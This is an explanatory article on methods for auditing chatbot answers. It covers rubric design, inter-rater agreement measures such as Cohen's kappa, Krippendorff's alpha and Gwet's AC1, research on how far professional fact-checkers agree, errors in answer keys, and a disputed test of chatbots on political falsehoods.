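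The first test also included questions with deliberate mistakes. One asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, when the limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. Most auditors would fail those answers, but in an overall score they lose only a few marks.

*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Media and Journalism Research Center, used experts rather than journalists to grade answers from eight free chatbots. It covered 30 combinations of country and topic in 15 countries, such as elections in Egypt and the healthcare system in Romania. One group of experts wrote a short reference text on each topic, and a different group used it to grade the answers. The graders scored each answer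 from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone, then averaged the four scores.

Grok had the highest overall average (4.59) and Meta AI the lowest (3.63). Country averages were mostly around 4. The chatbots described institutions well but often left out details that local experts thought essential. For example, they explained how Romania's hospitals are organised but largely omitted the series of hospital fires that has damaged public trust in them. The separate scores are more useful than the overall average for finding this kind of weakness, because an answer with the worst possible score for factuality and top scores for the rest would still average 4.0.

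Such averages can't be turned into error rates, because very different sets of answers can have the same average. Gemini scored 67% for accuracy in the 2026 Which? test, or about 13.4 marks out of 20, but that doesn't mean it was wrong a third of the time. The marks in the next table are all invented, but each set of 15 averages 67%.

| Accuracy marks for 15 answers | Failures if the pass mark is 10 | Failures if the pass mark is 15 |
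|---|---|---|
| Nine 13s and six 14s | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Ten 20s and five 0s | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Nine 9s and six 20s | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

With a pass mark of 10, the failure rate could be anything from 0% to 60%. To calculate the real rate, a reader would need each answer's mark and a pass mark, but neither study gives a pass mark. Scores from 1 to 5 are also easy to misread because the scale doesn't start at 0. An average of 4.0 is 75% of the way up, although 4 divided by 5 suggests 80%. Raters may also see the step from 1 to 2 as bigger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5, in which case the average has no clear meaning even as a measure of quality.

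Numeric scores can still help an auditor rank chatbots or notice small changes. But an auditor who uses them should also set a pass mark in advance and publish how many answers fell below it.

### Drafting and piloting a rubric

Auditors can find most of a rubric's problems by trying it on a small batch of answers before the main test. The batch sizes below are rough suggestions.

1. Write down who will use the result and which mistakes would hurt them, and choose criteria that catch those mistakes. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) is a good starting point. It defines eight kinds of inaccuracy and 14 kinds of sourcing problem, with examples of most from real answers. Don't use them all. Journalists in the EBU study reported that a single answer could take several hours to check, so every extra criterion leaves time for fewer answers.

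2. Read 20 or 30 real answers and note everything wrong with them before settling the criteria. This can turn up flaws that nobody would have predicted, such as Gemini's false credits to broadcasters.

3. Decide where each kind of flaw belongs. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members, which matched the 2023 article it cited but was out of date. The EBU files this under accuracy, but a rater could just as well call it a sourcing problem. If raters record it under both, a single mistake lowers an average score twice.

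4. Define the severity threshold with examples from just above and just below it. "Materially mislead" is too vague on its own. For voting questions, a flaw could be significant if someone who acted on the answer might lose their vote. In the invented election answer discussed earlier, the wrong closing time for polling stations would then be significant and the wrong date for the prime minister's announcement would be minor. If the rubric uses a numeric scale, describe every score, as Dragomir and colleagues did.

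5. Write the combination rule and the headline before the test, with a blank for the number. If the headline is "__% of answers could cost someone their vote", an answer shouldn't fail because of a missing link.

6. Add rules for awkward cases, such as refusals, late caveats, missing links and facts that changed after the test. Decide what to do with "don't know" as well. The EBU appears to have kept these grades in the total, which in effect treats them as passes. For accuracy there were only 41, so it hardly mattered, but on a harder topic it could.

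7. Ask at least two raters to grade the same 30 to 50 answers separately. Hide the names of the chatbots and shuffle the order, as the BBC did. Discuss every disagreement and rewrite the rule that caused it. Then test the new version on fresh answers, because the raters will remember what they agreed about the old ones.

8. Calculate the pilot's failure rate with two or three different thresholds. If it jumps from 20% to 80%, plan to publish both figures. After that, leave the rubric alone. If a rule has to change during the main test, regrade the earlier answers too, and publish the grades for each criterion so that other people can apply their own threshold.

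## Measuring how far raters agree

A pilot won't settle every disagreement between raters. The remaining disagreements affect the published failure rate, so the auditor needs to know how common they are. Auditors usually have two people grade the same answers separately, then compare the grades.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. In an invented example, two raters grade the same 400 answers of this kind. Each rater flags 20 as failures, but only 10 of those answers are flagged by both.

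| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A flags** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Rater A passes** | 10 | 370 | 380 |
| **Total** | 20 | 380 | 400 |

### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of answers that both raters graded the same. Here it is 380 out of 400, or 95%. Two people who each flagged 5% of the answers at random, without reading them, would score nearly as high, agreeing on about 90.5%.

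Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement is the product of the two raters' flag rates plus the product of their pass rates, or 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

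Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For two raters and a few hundred answers, alpha is almost the same as kappa, and here it is also 0.47. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains that alpha also works with any number of raters, with scales as well as categories, and with missing grades. It therefore suits large audits in which each rater grades only some of the answers. The auditor has to specify what kind of scale the grades form, because this changes the result. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four raters give 12 items grades from 1 to 5, with seven grades missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the grades are treated only as labels, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. With ranks or numbers, a disagreement between close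 grades counts for less than one between distant grades.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) argues that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they probably aren't guessing much if nearly all the grades are passes. For pass-or-fail grades, the estimate of chance agreement is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share flagged. That is 0.095 here, so AC1 is (0.95 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.94.

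| Measure | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | To show how many grades are in dispute | Looks high when nearly everything passes |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters who grade all the same answers | Falls when failures are rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, scales or missing grades | Also falls when failures are rare |
| Gwet's AC1 | Rare failures, alongside kappa or alpha | Can be high even if raters never flag the same answer |

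*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) covers many other measures, including Fleiss' kappa for three or more raters and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two ratings are close on a scale.

### Why rare failures lower kappa

The two raters agreed on 95% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.47 because failures were rare. Chance alone would have produced 90.5% agreement, and the raters achieved 4.5 of the remaining 9.5 points. If each had flagged half of the answers and they had still agreed on 95%, kappa would have been 0.90.

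Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it often occurs in practice. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), only 11.8% of people's answers to a yes-or-no question about completeness were "yes". Kappa was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes four studies in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Raters agreed on more than 85% of the labels, but alpha was below 0.45.

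The low kappa reflects a real problem that relying on AC1 alone could hide. Rater B flagged only half of the answers that rater A flagged, and the 95% agreement comes almost entirely from answers that neither rater flagged. This matters to an auditor who plans to publish a list of failures or name the chatbots responsible.

AC1 can hide this problem. In Gwet's example, two raters sort 125 people into two categories. They agree on 118 people, or 94.4%, but never both choose the rarer category for the same person. A statistic closely related to kappa is −0.03 for these data, which Gwet considers contrary to intuition, while AC1 is 0.94. If the rarer category were "inaccurate answer", the raters would have an almost perfect AC1 without agreeing on a single inaccurate answer.

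A simple remedy is to report agreement on failures separately. This is twice the number of answers that both raters flagged, divided by the total number of both raters' flags combined. For the table above, that gives 20 / 40, or 50%.

The same ratings can earn different verbal labels depending on the agreement statistic. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* calculated both measures from the same psychiatric diagnoses. For one pair of raters, kappa was 0.57 and AC1 was 0.76, or "moderate" and "substantial" on a widely used scale. That scale was meant for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1. For alpha, Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* gives Krippendorff's customary minimum as 0.80, with 0.667 as the lowest limit for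 tentative conclusions. An auditor should choose the measures before grading starts, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards.

All these statistics are imprecise when failures are rare. Even with 400 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.47 runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.7. With 100 answers, changing a single grade can shift kappa noticeably. If two raters each flag five answers and have three in common, kappa is 0.58. If one rater then changes one of those three to a pass, kappa drops to 0.42.

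### Inconsistent raters and strict raters

Raters can disagree because they apply the rubric inconsistently or because one of them is consistently stricter than the other. The next table shows two invented pairs of raters who each graded 100 answers.

| | Inconsistent pair | Pair with a strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 10 | 10 |
| Only rater A flags | 10 | 0 |
| Only rater B flags | 10 | 20 |
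| Neither flags | 70 | 70 |
| Failure rate from rater A | 20% | 10% |
| Failure rate from rater B | 20% | 30% |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Percentage agreement and kappa are about the same for both pairs of raters, so the auditor can't use either to tell which problem it has, but can tell by comparing the share of answers each rater fails. In the pair with a strict rater, the published failure rate could be 10% or 30% depending on who did the grading, and collecting more answers wouldn't help.

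Differences in strictness between raters distort the results most when different people grade different chatbots, because the chatbot with the strictest rater looks worst. The auditor can prevent this by assigning answers to raters at random, so that every rater grades some answers from every chatbot.

Inconsistent grading can also bias the result, though less obviously. Suppose 5% of answers are inaccurate and a rater misgrades 3% of all answers at random. The rater will flag 7.7% as inaccurate, because there are many more accurate answers to flag by mistake than inaccurate ones to miss.

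Correlation is a poor way to check whether one rater is stricter than another. James points out that two raters' scores can be perfectly correlated even if one rater always scores lower. If one rater gives five answers 16, 14, 12, 11 and 8 out of 20, and another gives each answer three marks fewer, their scores are perfectly correlated. But with a pass mark of 10, the first rater fails one answer and the second fails three.

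A rater can be stricter than others on one criterion but not on another. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot for students' policy questions, whose developers had three people grade its answers from 0 to 2. On whether the answers were grounded in the source documents, the raters' averages were almost identical (1.64, 1.62 and 1.64) and alpha was 0.89. On correctness, one rater averaged 1.14 and the others 1.28 and 1.30, and alpha was 0.69. All three gave the same correctness score to 56% of the answers.

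An auditor can also check whether each rater grades consistently. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gave its raters five questions twice. If a rater grades the same answer differently the second time, the rubric may be too vague or the rater may be tired. If each rater is consistent but the raters disagree with one another, they probably interpret the rubric differently, which the auditor can fix with a clearer rule.

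### How the rule for disagreements changes the failure rate

Suppose two raters each flag 20% of the answers and their kappa is 0.5. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so they agree on 84% of the answers. Out of every 100 answers, both flag 12, exactly one flags 16, and neither flags 72. The auditor needs a rule for deciding the final grade of the 16 on which they disagree.

| Rule | Published failure rate |
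|---|---|
| Both raters must flag the answer | 12% |
| Use one rater's grades | 20% |
| One flag is enough | 28% |

The highest and lowest rates differ by 16 points, which equals the share of answers in dispute. Percentage agreement is more useful than kappa here because it shows how much the rule can change the failure rate. If raters agree on 84% of answers, the rule can change it by up to 16 points. In the earlier example with 95% agreement, the rule could raise the rate from 2.5% to 7.5%, which is only 5 points but triples the rate.

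The most accurate rule depends on the kind of mistakes the raters make. Suppose these mistakes are independent. If the raters sometimes miss errors but never raise false alarms, the grades above imply that 33% of the answers are inaccurate. Each rater would find 60% of these (20 out of 33), both would find 36% (12), and at least one would find 84% (28). If they sometimes raise false alarms but never miss an error, only 11% of the answers are inaccurate. So the same grades fit any failure rate from 11% to 33%.

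In accuracy audits, missed errors are probably a bigger problem than false alarms. Raters usually have to point to something wrong when they flag an answer, but they can pass one just because they didn't notice the error. Majority vote is therefore a poor way to settle factual disputes. Another person should check the evidence, and if it shows a serious error, the answer should fail even if two out of three raters missed it.

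### Why broadcasters' results ranged from 26% to 67%

The EBU and BBC study is a good test of how much grading matters, because 22 broadcasters used the same core questions and rubric. They produced 23 sets of gradings, since Finland's Yle graded answers in both Finnish and Swedish. Across these sets, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with a significant accuracy issue ranged from 8% to 40%.

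Some of that spread is due to chance. Each set contained about 118 answers. At the overall rate of 45%, the standard error (the typical random error in one set's result) is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 118), or about 4.6 points. Across 23 sets, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 18 points between the highest and lowest results, but the actual gap was 41 points.

| Significant issue | Overall | Lowest set | Highest set | Actual gap | Typical gap from chance alone |
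|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 26% | 67% | 41 points | 18 points |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% | 37 points | 16 points |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% | 8% | 40% | 32 points | 14 points |
| Context | 14% | 4% | 24% | 20 points | 12 points |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% | 16 points | 8 points |
| Accuracy of direct quotes | 12% | 2% | 25% | 23 points | 19 points |

*Rates from the EBU. The last column assumes equal-sized sets and independent answers.*

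The gap for direct quotes is only slightly wider than chance would produce. Checking a quote mostly means comparing it with the source, while deciding whether an inaccuracy is "significant" takes much more judgement. This could mean that differences in judgement widened the gaps on the other criteria. The evidence is weak, though, because each set had only about 46 answers with quotes.

The EBU thinks that differences in how broadcasters applied the rubric probably explain some of the variation, but it names other possible causes. Assistants may be better at some languages than others, and may find fewer good sources in some. Some broadcasters also have websites that are harder for assistants to use. At least one difference clearly didn't come from the raters' judgement. Direct links were missing significantly less often from answers in English, and a missing link automatically counted as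 a significant sourcing issue.

The answers themselves also differed. When asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that he was mainly targeting the European Union. Language can't explain the gap between DW's 53% and the BBC's 37%, because both results came from questions in English. The gap might come from stricter grading at DW, the BBC's extra questions, or the requests for different broadcasters' material.

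The study included several steps to make the grading consistent. Research specialists reviewed the wording of the rubric's questions. Journalists received written and video briefings, with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues for each criterion. When the project teams reviewed the significant issues, they compared similar cases and consulted the original rater where necessary. The central team then checked the data again, although each broadcaster remained responsible for its own data.

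These checks probably reduced inconsistency, but they can't show how much remained. Reviewing only the flagged answers also tends to lower the failure rate. In the example with two raters who each flag 20%, a second rater who reviewed only the answers the first had flagged would reduce the rate to 12% and find none of the errors the first had missed.

The broadcasters could have swapped some of their answers to distinguish strict grading from bad answers, since many of the sets shared a language: four were in English, three in German, three in French and two in Dutch. If DW and the BBC had each graded the same 60 answers without knowing whose set each came from, any consistent difference between their failure rates would have come from the raters.

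### Grading answers twice

Few readers can check how consistently an audit's raters worked. Neither the EBU study nor *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports an agreement statistic. The latter does report that Gemini's answers to the same prompt differed 17% of the time in whether they supported a false claim, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots. These figures measure how much the chatbots' answers varied, not the raters' consistency. Dragomir and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of experts might have rated neutrality or balance differently. An auditor can measure and report rater agreement with fairly little extra work.

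**New raters need training.** Anyone who didn't take part in the pilot should first grade some of its answers and compare the failure rate they find with the other raters'. James cites evidence that feedback and well-chosen examples make new raters more consistent. The agreement statistics should exclude these practice grades.

To measure agreement, an auditor can have a second rater grade a random share of the answers. For most audits, a fifth is a reasonable start. The second rater shouldn't see the first rater's grades or know which chatbot wrote the answer. If failures are rare, a random fifth may contain hardly any. In an audit of 600 answers with a 5% failure rate, it would contain about six. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests balancing the numbers of positive and negative cases when planning a reliability study. An auditor can get closer to that by having the second rater grade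 every answer the first one flagged, mixed in with a random fifth of those the first one passed. Each passed answer in the sample then has to count five times in the calculations, or the sample will exaggerate how common failures are.

Auditors should report agreement for each criterion, because a total score can hide serious disagreement. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters grading students' written answers barely agreed about the conclusions on one task, although agreement on the total scores remained stable. For each criterion, the auditor should publish the table of agreements and disagreements so that readers can calculate the statistic they prefer. Publishing each rater's failure rate and a confidence interval for kappa or alpha also helps.

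Auditors should keep raters' original grades after settling disputes. Raters usually agree about an answer once they have discussed it, so agreement statistics should come from the grades they gave beforehand. Publishing those grades also lets readers see what the failure rate would be under a different rule for settling disputes.

If the budget allows, several raters can grade every answer and their grades can be averaged. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.57 for one person's grades, below Krippendorff's lower limit. The panel's average grades had a reliability of 0.80 on a related measure. Averaging removes much of the random inconsistency, but it doesn't help if the whole panel is too strict or too lenient.

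Raters can agree and still be wrong. James notes that they may agree because the guidelines are too simple or because they share a bias, and that tight deadlines may increase agreement by encouraging superficial judgements. Two hurried raters might both miss the same wrong date, for example. Auditors can detect such shared mistakes by mixing answers with known errors, and others they have already verified, in with the real ones. If raters in the earlier example caught only 60% of the planted errors and passed all the verified answers, the true failure rate would be closer to 33% than to the 20% each reported.

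## What studies of professional fact-checkers show

An auditor needs established facts to grade answers against, and these often come from professional fact-checkers. NPR, for example, took its answer key from NewsGuard's fact-checks. Researchers have tested how much fact-checkers agree by comparing their verdicts on the same claims. Some found almost perfect agreement and others very little, mainly because they compared different kinds of claims and defined disagreement differently.

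### How often fact-checkers check the same claim

Two fact-checking organisations seldom check the same statement. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact, which rates statements from True to Pants on Fire, with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which gives misleading statements one to four "Pinocchios". Both organisations checked only about one in 10 of the statements she collected from the 2016 presidential race. The 77 clear matches made up 7% of PolitiFact's 1,178 fact-checks and 24% of the *Post*'s 325.

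Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to match claims on a larger scale. Snopes, a site that investigates rumours, published 11,639 fact-checks between January 2016 and August 2022. Only 749 (6.4%) matched one of PolitiFact's. About 10% of the American fact-checks from Logically, which combines human checkers with AI, matched PolitiFact's, as did under 1% of those from the Australian Associated Press.

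Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found far more overlap, because the *Washington Post* had tried to catalogue every false or misleading claim that Donald Trump made as president. Its database of more than 30,000 statements included 77% of the Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. But of 100 randomly chosen PolitiFact fact-checks, Snopes had covered only eight and FactCheck.org 21.

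These studies can therefore measure agreement only on claims that two organisations both thought worth checking. Such claims are probably easier than average to settle. PolitiFact, for example, considers whether a statement contains a verifiable fact before deciding to check it. Because overlap is low, two audits based on different fact-checkers' work may also test mostly different claims, even in the same month.

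### Plain falsehoods and half-truths

*Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (Amazeen, 2015) reports some of the highest agreement. It examines claims in 2008 and 2012 presidential campaign advertisements that at least two of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the *Post* had checked. According to Ballotpedia's *Academic studies of political fact-checking*, even the pair that agreed least agreed 95% of the time. An earlier study by Amazeen of the 2008 campaign alone also found high agreement in a small set of claims. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* lists 53 claims for 2008 and 97 for 2012, with 95% to 100% agreement for every combination of fact-checkers.

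Amazeen grouped together all verdicts that a claim was false to any degree, so a slight exaggeration counted the same as an outright invention. Nearly all the claims were false, so the fact-checkers would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.66. If the fact-checkers agreed on 97% of claims, that alpha implies they would have agreed on about 91% by chance. Amazeen considered the alpha acceptable, although it is just below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667.

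Lim kept the finer grades and found much less agreement. In the abstract of her 2017 working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), she reported a kappa of 0.52, which she described as much lower than social scientists accept. In the published version, she concluded that the two outlets did fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but agreed much less often on statements in the range of "Half True" or "Mostly False".

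Lim also reported in the working paper that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings. The journalism institute Poynter (2017) found no such cases in her data. Lim had split each scale in half, so neighbouring ratings on either side of the split counted as opposites. In four cases, PolitiFact rated the statement Mostly False and the *Post* gave it two Pinocchios. In three others, PolitiFact rated it Half True and the *Post* gave it three.

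Merging rating categories never lowers percentage agreement, because ratings that matched before still match. But any remaining disagreement then looks complete, and how much remains depends on where the researcher divides the scale. Amazeen divided it between true and slightly false, where her data had few claims, while Lim divided it in the middle, where fact-checkers disagree most. An auditor who sets a severity threshold faces the same problem if many answers lie close to it.

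Lee and colleagues found that Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings to 521 of the 749 matching claims (70%). Merging True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False raised this to 74%. The researchers then read the 228 pairs with different ratings and attributed 98 of the differences to Snopes' extra categories, such as Scam and Satire. They attributed another 59 to differences in focus and 13 to timing, and found that 57 pairs weren't really the same claim. That left one contradiction, over whether Ben Carson, a former presidential candidate, had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. He had written "anyone", which Snopes took to mean immigrants and PolitiFact took to include any American.

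The figure of one contradiction in 749 overstates how much Snopes and PolitiFact agreed. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because their office budgets had gone up. Lee and colleagues count this as a difference in focus, but an auditor would have to choose one verdict for the answer key. If we count differences in focus as disagreements and exclude the 57 mismatched pairs, the two sites disagreed on 60 of 692 claims, or about 9%. The researchers also didn't check the pairs with identical ratings by hand. Some of those may be mismatches too, since about a quarter of the software's matches were wrong in a test on Lim's data.

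Markowitz and colleagues found the same pattern in the verdicts on Trump. PolitiFact and the *Post* almost always agreed that a statement was false, but their severity ratings for 109 statements had a correlation of only 0.45. They agreed nearly perfectly on claims that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, while the *Post*'s Pinocchio ratings for half-truths looked almost random. For example, PolitiFact rated Trump's claim to have won environmental awards half true because he had received one for donating land, while the *Post* gave the claim four Pinocchios.

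The near-complete agreement on falsity is partly a result of the design. The *Post*'s database contained only false and misleading statements, so a statement that the *Post* had judged true would have looked unchecked. The researchers could test whether the *Post* had disputed statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, and found only one of those 64 statements in the database.

Fact-checkers may not examine the same questions when they cover broad political topics. Marietta, Barker and Bowser, in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (2015), looked at what PolitiFact, the *Post* and FactCheck.org had published on climate change, racism and the national debt. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the three agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism.

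### Fact-checkers who couldn't choose the claims

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) avoided the overlap problem by hiring three experienced fact-checkers to research the same 207 articles. Facebook's software had picked out the articles as widely shared, possibly misleading, or about civic or health topics. The fact-checkers rated each one true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three agreed on 49% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42%, and all three differed on 9%. Kappa was 0.38. On a finer accuracy scale, the average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest.

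On average, two of these fact-checkers agreed on about 63% of the articles (49.3% plus a third of 42.0%). An auditor who used one of them as the answer key would therefore mark an equally skilled colleague wrong about 37% of the time. A chatbot marked wrong equally often on such articles might be no worse than a professional.

| Study | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Amazeen | Claims in campaign advertisements | 95% or more on true versus false |
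| Lim | Candidates' statements | Kappa of 0.52 in the working paper |
| Marietta and colleagues | Three disputed political questions | Agreement on climate change, disagreement on the debt |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 matching claims | 70% identical ratings |
| Markowitz and colleagues | Trump's statements as president | Near-complete on falsity; correlation of 0.45 on severity |
| Allen and colleagues | 207 articles chosen by software | 49% unanimous; kappa of 0.38 |

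Nearly all this evidence concerns American material in English, so auditors elsewhere should measure agreement among their own fact-checkers.

Allen and colleagues also asked 1,128 untrained Americans to rate articles from the headline and opening alone. With the publisher's name shown, the average rating of eight people matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another. That comparison favours the crowd somewhat, because averages contain less random error than one person's ratings. Crowds did worse on articles that divided the fact-checkers. Given one true article and one that wasn't, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher at least 90% of the time if the fact-checkers had been unanimous, and 74% to 78% if they hadn't.

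An auditor could use a small crowd to cheaply flag answers for closer checking, at about 90 cents an article in this study. But the auditor should assign the answers at random, as Allen and colleagues did. On X, volunteers choose which posts to write Community Notes on, and *Trust the crowd* cites evidence that volunteer fact-checkers more often pick claims from people with opposing views.

### What this means for two kinds of audit

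NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on plainly false stories, such as the one about Ukraine bombing its own monastery. Another team of fact-checkers would probably have produced almost the same answer key. The two teams would be less likely to agree on the grades, because a chatbot can answer a question about a plain falsehood with a half-truth. Professionals disagree about text like Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France, which included a caveat only late in the response.

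The EBU and BBC asked journalists to judge an answer's context and whether it presented opinion as fact. These judgements resemble the choice between Half True and Mostly False, so some of the spread between broadcasters is expected, given the fact-checker studies. An auditor who grades context or balance needs several raters for each answer and should report those criteria separately from plain factual errors.

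### Whether fact-checkers treat judgements as facts

Uscinski and Butler (2013) argue in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* that fact-checking has more basic problems than inconsistent ratings. They object that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the event. According to Ballotpedia, they also criticised verdicts on simple claims about cause and effect. In their view, fact-checkers assume that facts are unambiguous and so mistake political disagreement for lying.

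Amazeen replied that Uscinski and Butler had taken examples from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and had offered no figures for some of their criticisms. She studied campaign advertisements to provide such figures. She reasoned that if separate organisations reach the same conclusion, it is probably right.

Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as well as shared access to the truth. He also noted that her data lacked "true" verdicts, which made agreement almost inevitable however the fact-checkers reasoned.

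Uscinski is right that agreement among fact-checkers doesn't prove accuracy. Shared bias is a poor explanation for agreement about whether a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen existed, but it is a more serious worry for claims about the consequences of the national debt, which depend on forecasts and economic theory. Uscinski and Amazeen also disagree less than they seem to. Amazeen defends fact-checking as a response to unambiguous deception, and Uscinski allowed that it could benefit society if journalists kept to verifiable claims and used consistent methods.

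Before the 2012 election, according to the American Press Institute, PolitiFact introduced a set of questions for every rating, partly because outsiders thought it sometimes relied too much on context. Its journalists now ask whether a claim is literally true, whether it can be read another way, and how they handled similar claims before. *Fact-Checking in Journalism* (Suomalainen, Nykänen and colleagues, 2025) argues that fact-checkers should openly acknowledge the subjective parts of their work.

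An auditor can avoid much of this dispute by splitting compound claims and leaving out predictions. Questions about causes can stay in if the answer key describes the disagreement. For example, if economists are divided on whether a tax cut created jobs, a chatbot asked about it should pass if it explains the division and fail if it confidently picks a side.

### Errors in the answer key

Even when a question has one right answer, the answer key may be wrong. For example, the key to a tax question may use last year's allowance. In a 50-question test, one such uncorrected mistake can change a chatbot's score by two percentage points.

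Like a rater's random mistakes, errors in the key matter most when chatbots are accurate. Suppose an audit consists of yes-or-no questions, the chatbot is wrong on a share *f* of them, and the key is wrong on a share *k*, independently of the chatbot. The auditor marks a right answer as wrong whenever the key is mistaken, and marks a wrong answer as right when it matches the mistake:

measured failure rate = *f* × (1 − *k*) + (1 − *f*) × *k*

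If 3% of the answers in an auditor's key were wrong, a chatbot that is wrong 30% of the time would be recorded as wrong 31.2% of the time, which hardly matters. But a chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time would be recorded as wrong 4.9% of the time, and more than half of those recorded failures would be the auditor's mistakes. Errors in the key also make differences between good chatbots look smaller. A chatbot that is wrong 4% of the time fails twice as often as one that is wrong 2% of the time, but its recorded failure rate would be 6.8%, only about 1.4 times as high.

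An answer key that was reasonable when written can also be out of date a few days later. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had received a Covid-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. PolitiFact rated it False three days later. A chatbot that said "there is no evidence either way" would have matched a key based on Snopes's rating but not one based on PolitiFact's, so each entry in a key needs a date.

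Very recent claims may not have a published fact-check. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* describes a workable substitute. The researchers hired six fact-checkers from national news organisations to assess new articles within a day or so, and treated their most common verdict as the correct answer. An auditor who does this should also publish how the verdicts split, because a four-to-two verdict is much weaker than a unanimous one.

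Rechecking every answer marked wrong will catch many errors in an answer key, but the auditor should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right, just as when looking for raters' mistakes. If several chatbots give the same "wrong" answer, the auditor should recheck the key, although the chatbots may have found the same bad source.

### A disputed test of political falsehoods

Slant in an answer key is harder to find than a plain mistake, because each entry may be defensible on its own. An August 2026 test by James Agresti, described in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance*, shows how the choice of questions and answers can be disputed even when the auditor publishes everything. Agresti is president of Just Facts, an American research institute that publishes facts about public policy.

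Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, each meant to draw out a falsehood popular on the political left or right. One asked whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as Trump had said. Just Facts marked "no" as correct because the United States ranked fifth of 36 developed countries in 2020. It put the questions to paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, using new accounts.

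The chatbots gave 74 false answers out of 400, according to the institute's answer key. The published percentages imply that 67 questions concerned falsehoods from the left and 33 from the right. The last column is derived from that split.

| Chatbot | Wrong on falsehoods from the left | Wrong on falsehoods from the right | Wrong out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 25% | 6% | 19 |
| Gemini | 24% | 9% | 19 |
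| Grok | 16% | 27% | 20 |
| Claude | 19% | 9% | 16 |

Agresti reports that the difference between the two sides was statistically significant only for ChatGPT. Because the split was uneven, weighting the sides equally would change the overall failure rates to about 22% for Grok and about 16% for ChatGPT, widening the gap from one percentage point to six.

The procedure has strengths. Just Facts revised its analysis plan after comments from three academics and finalised it before questioning the chatbots. It published the questions, the chatbots' answers and the evidence for its answer key, so critics can check every item. It worded the questions narrowly so that no informed person could honestly deny the answer. It also acknowledged that chatbots might do worse on the vaguer questions people usually ask.

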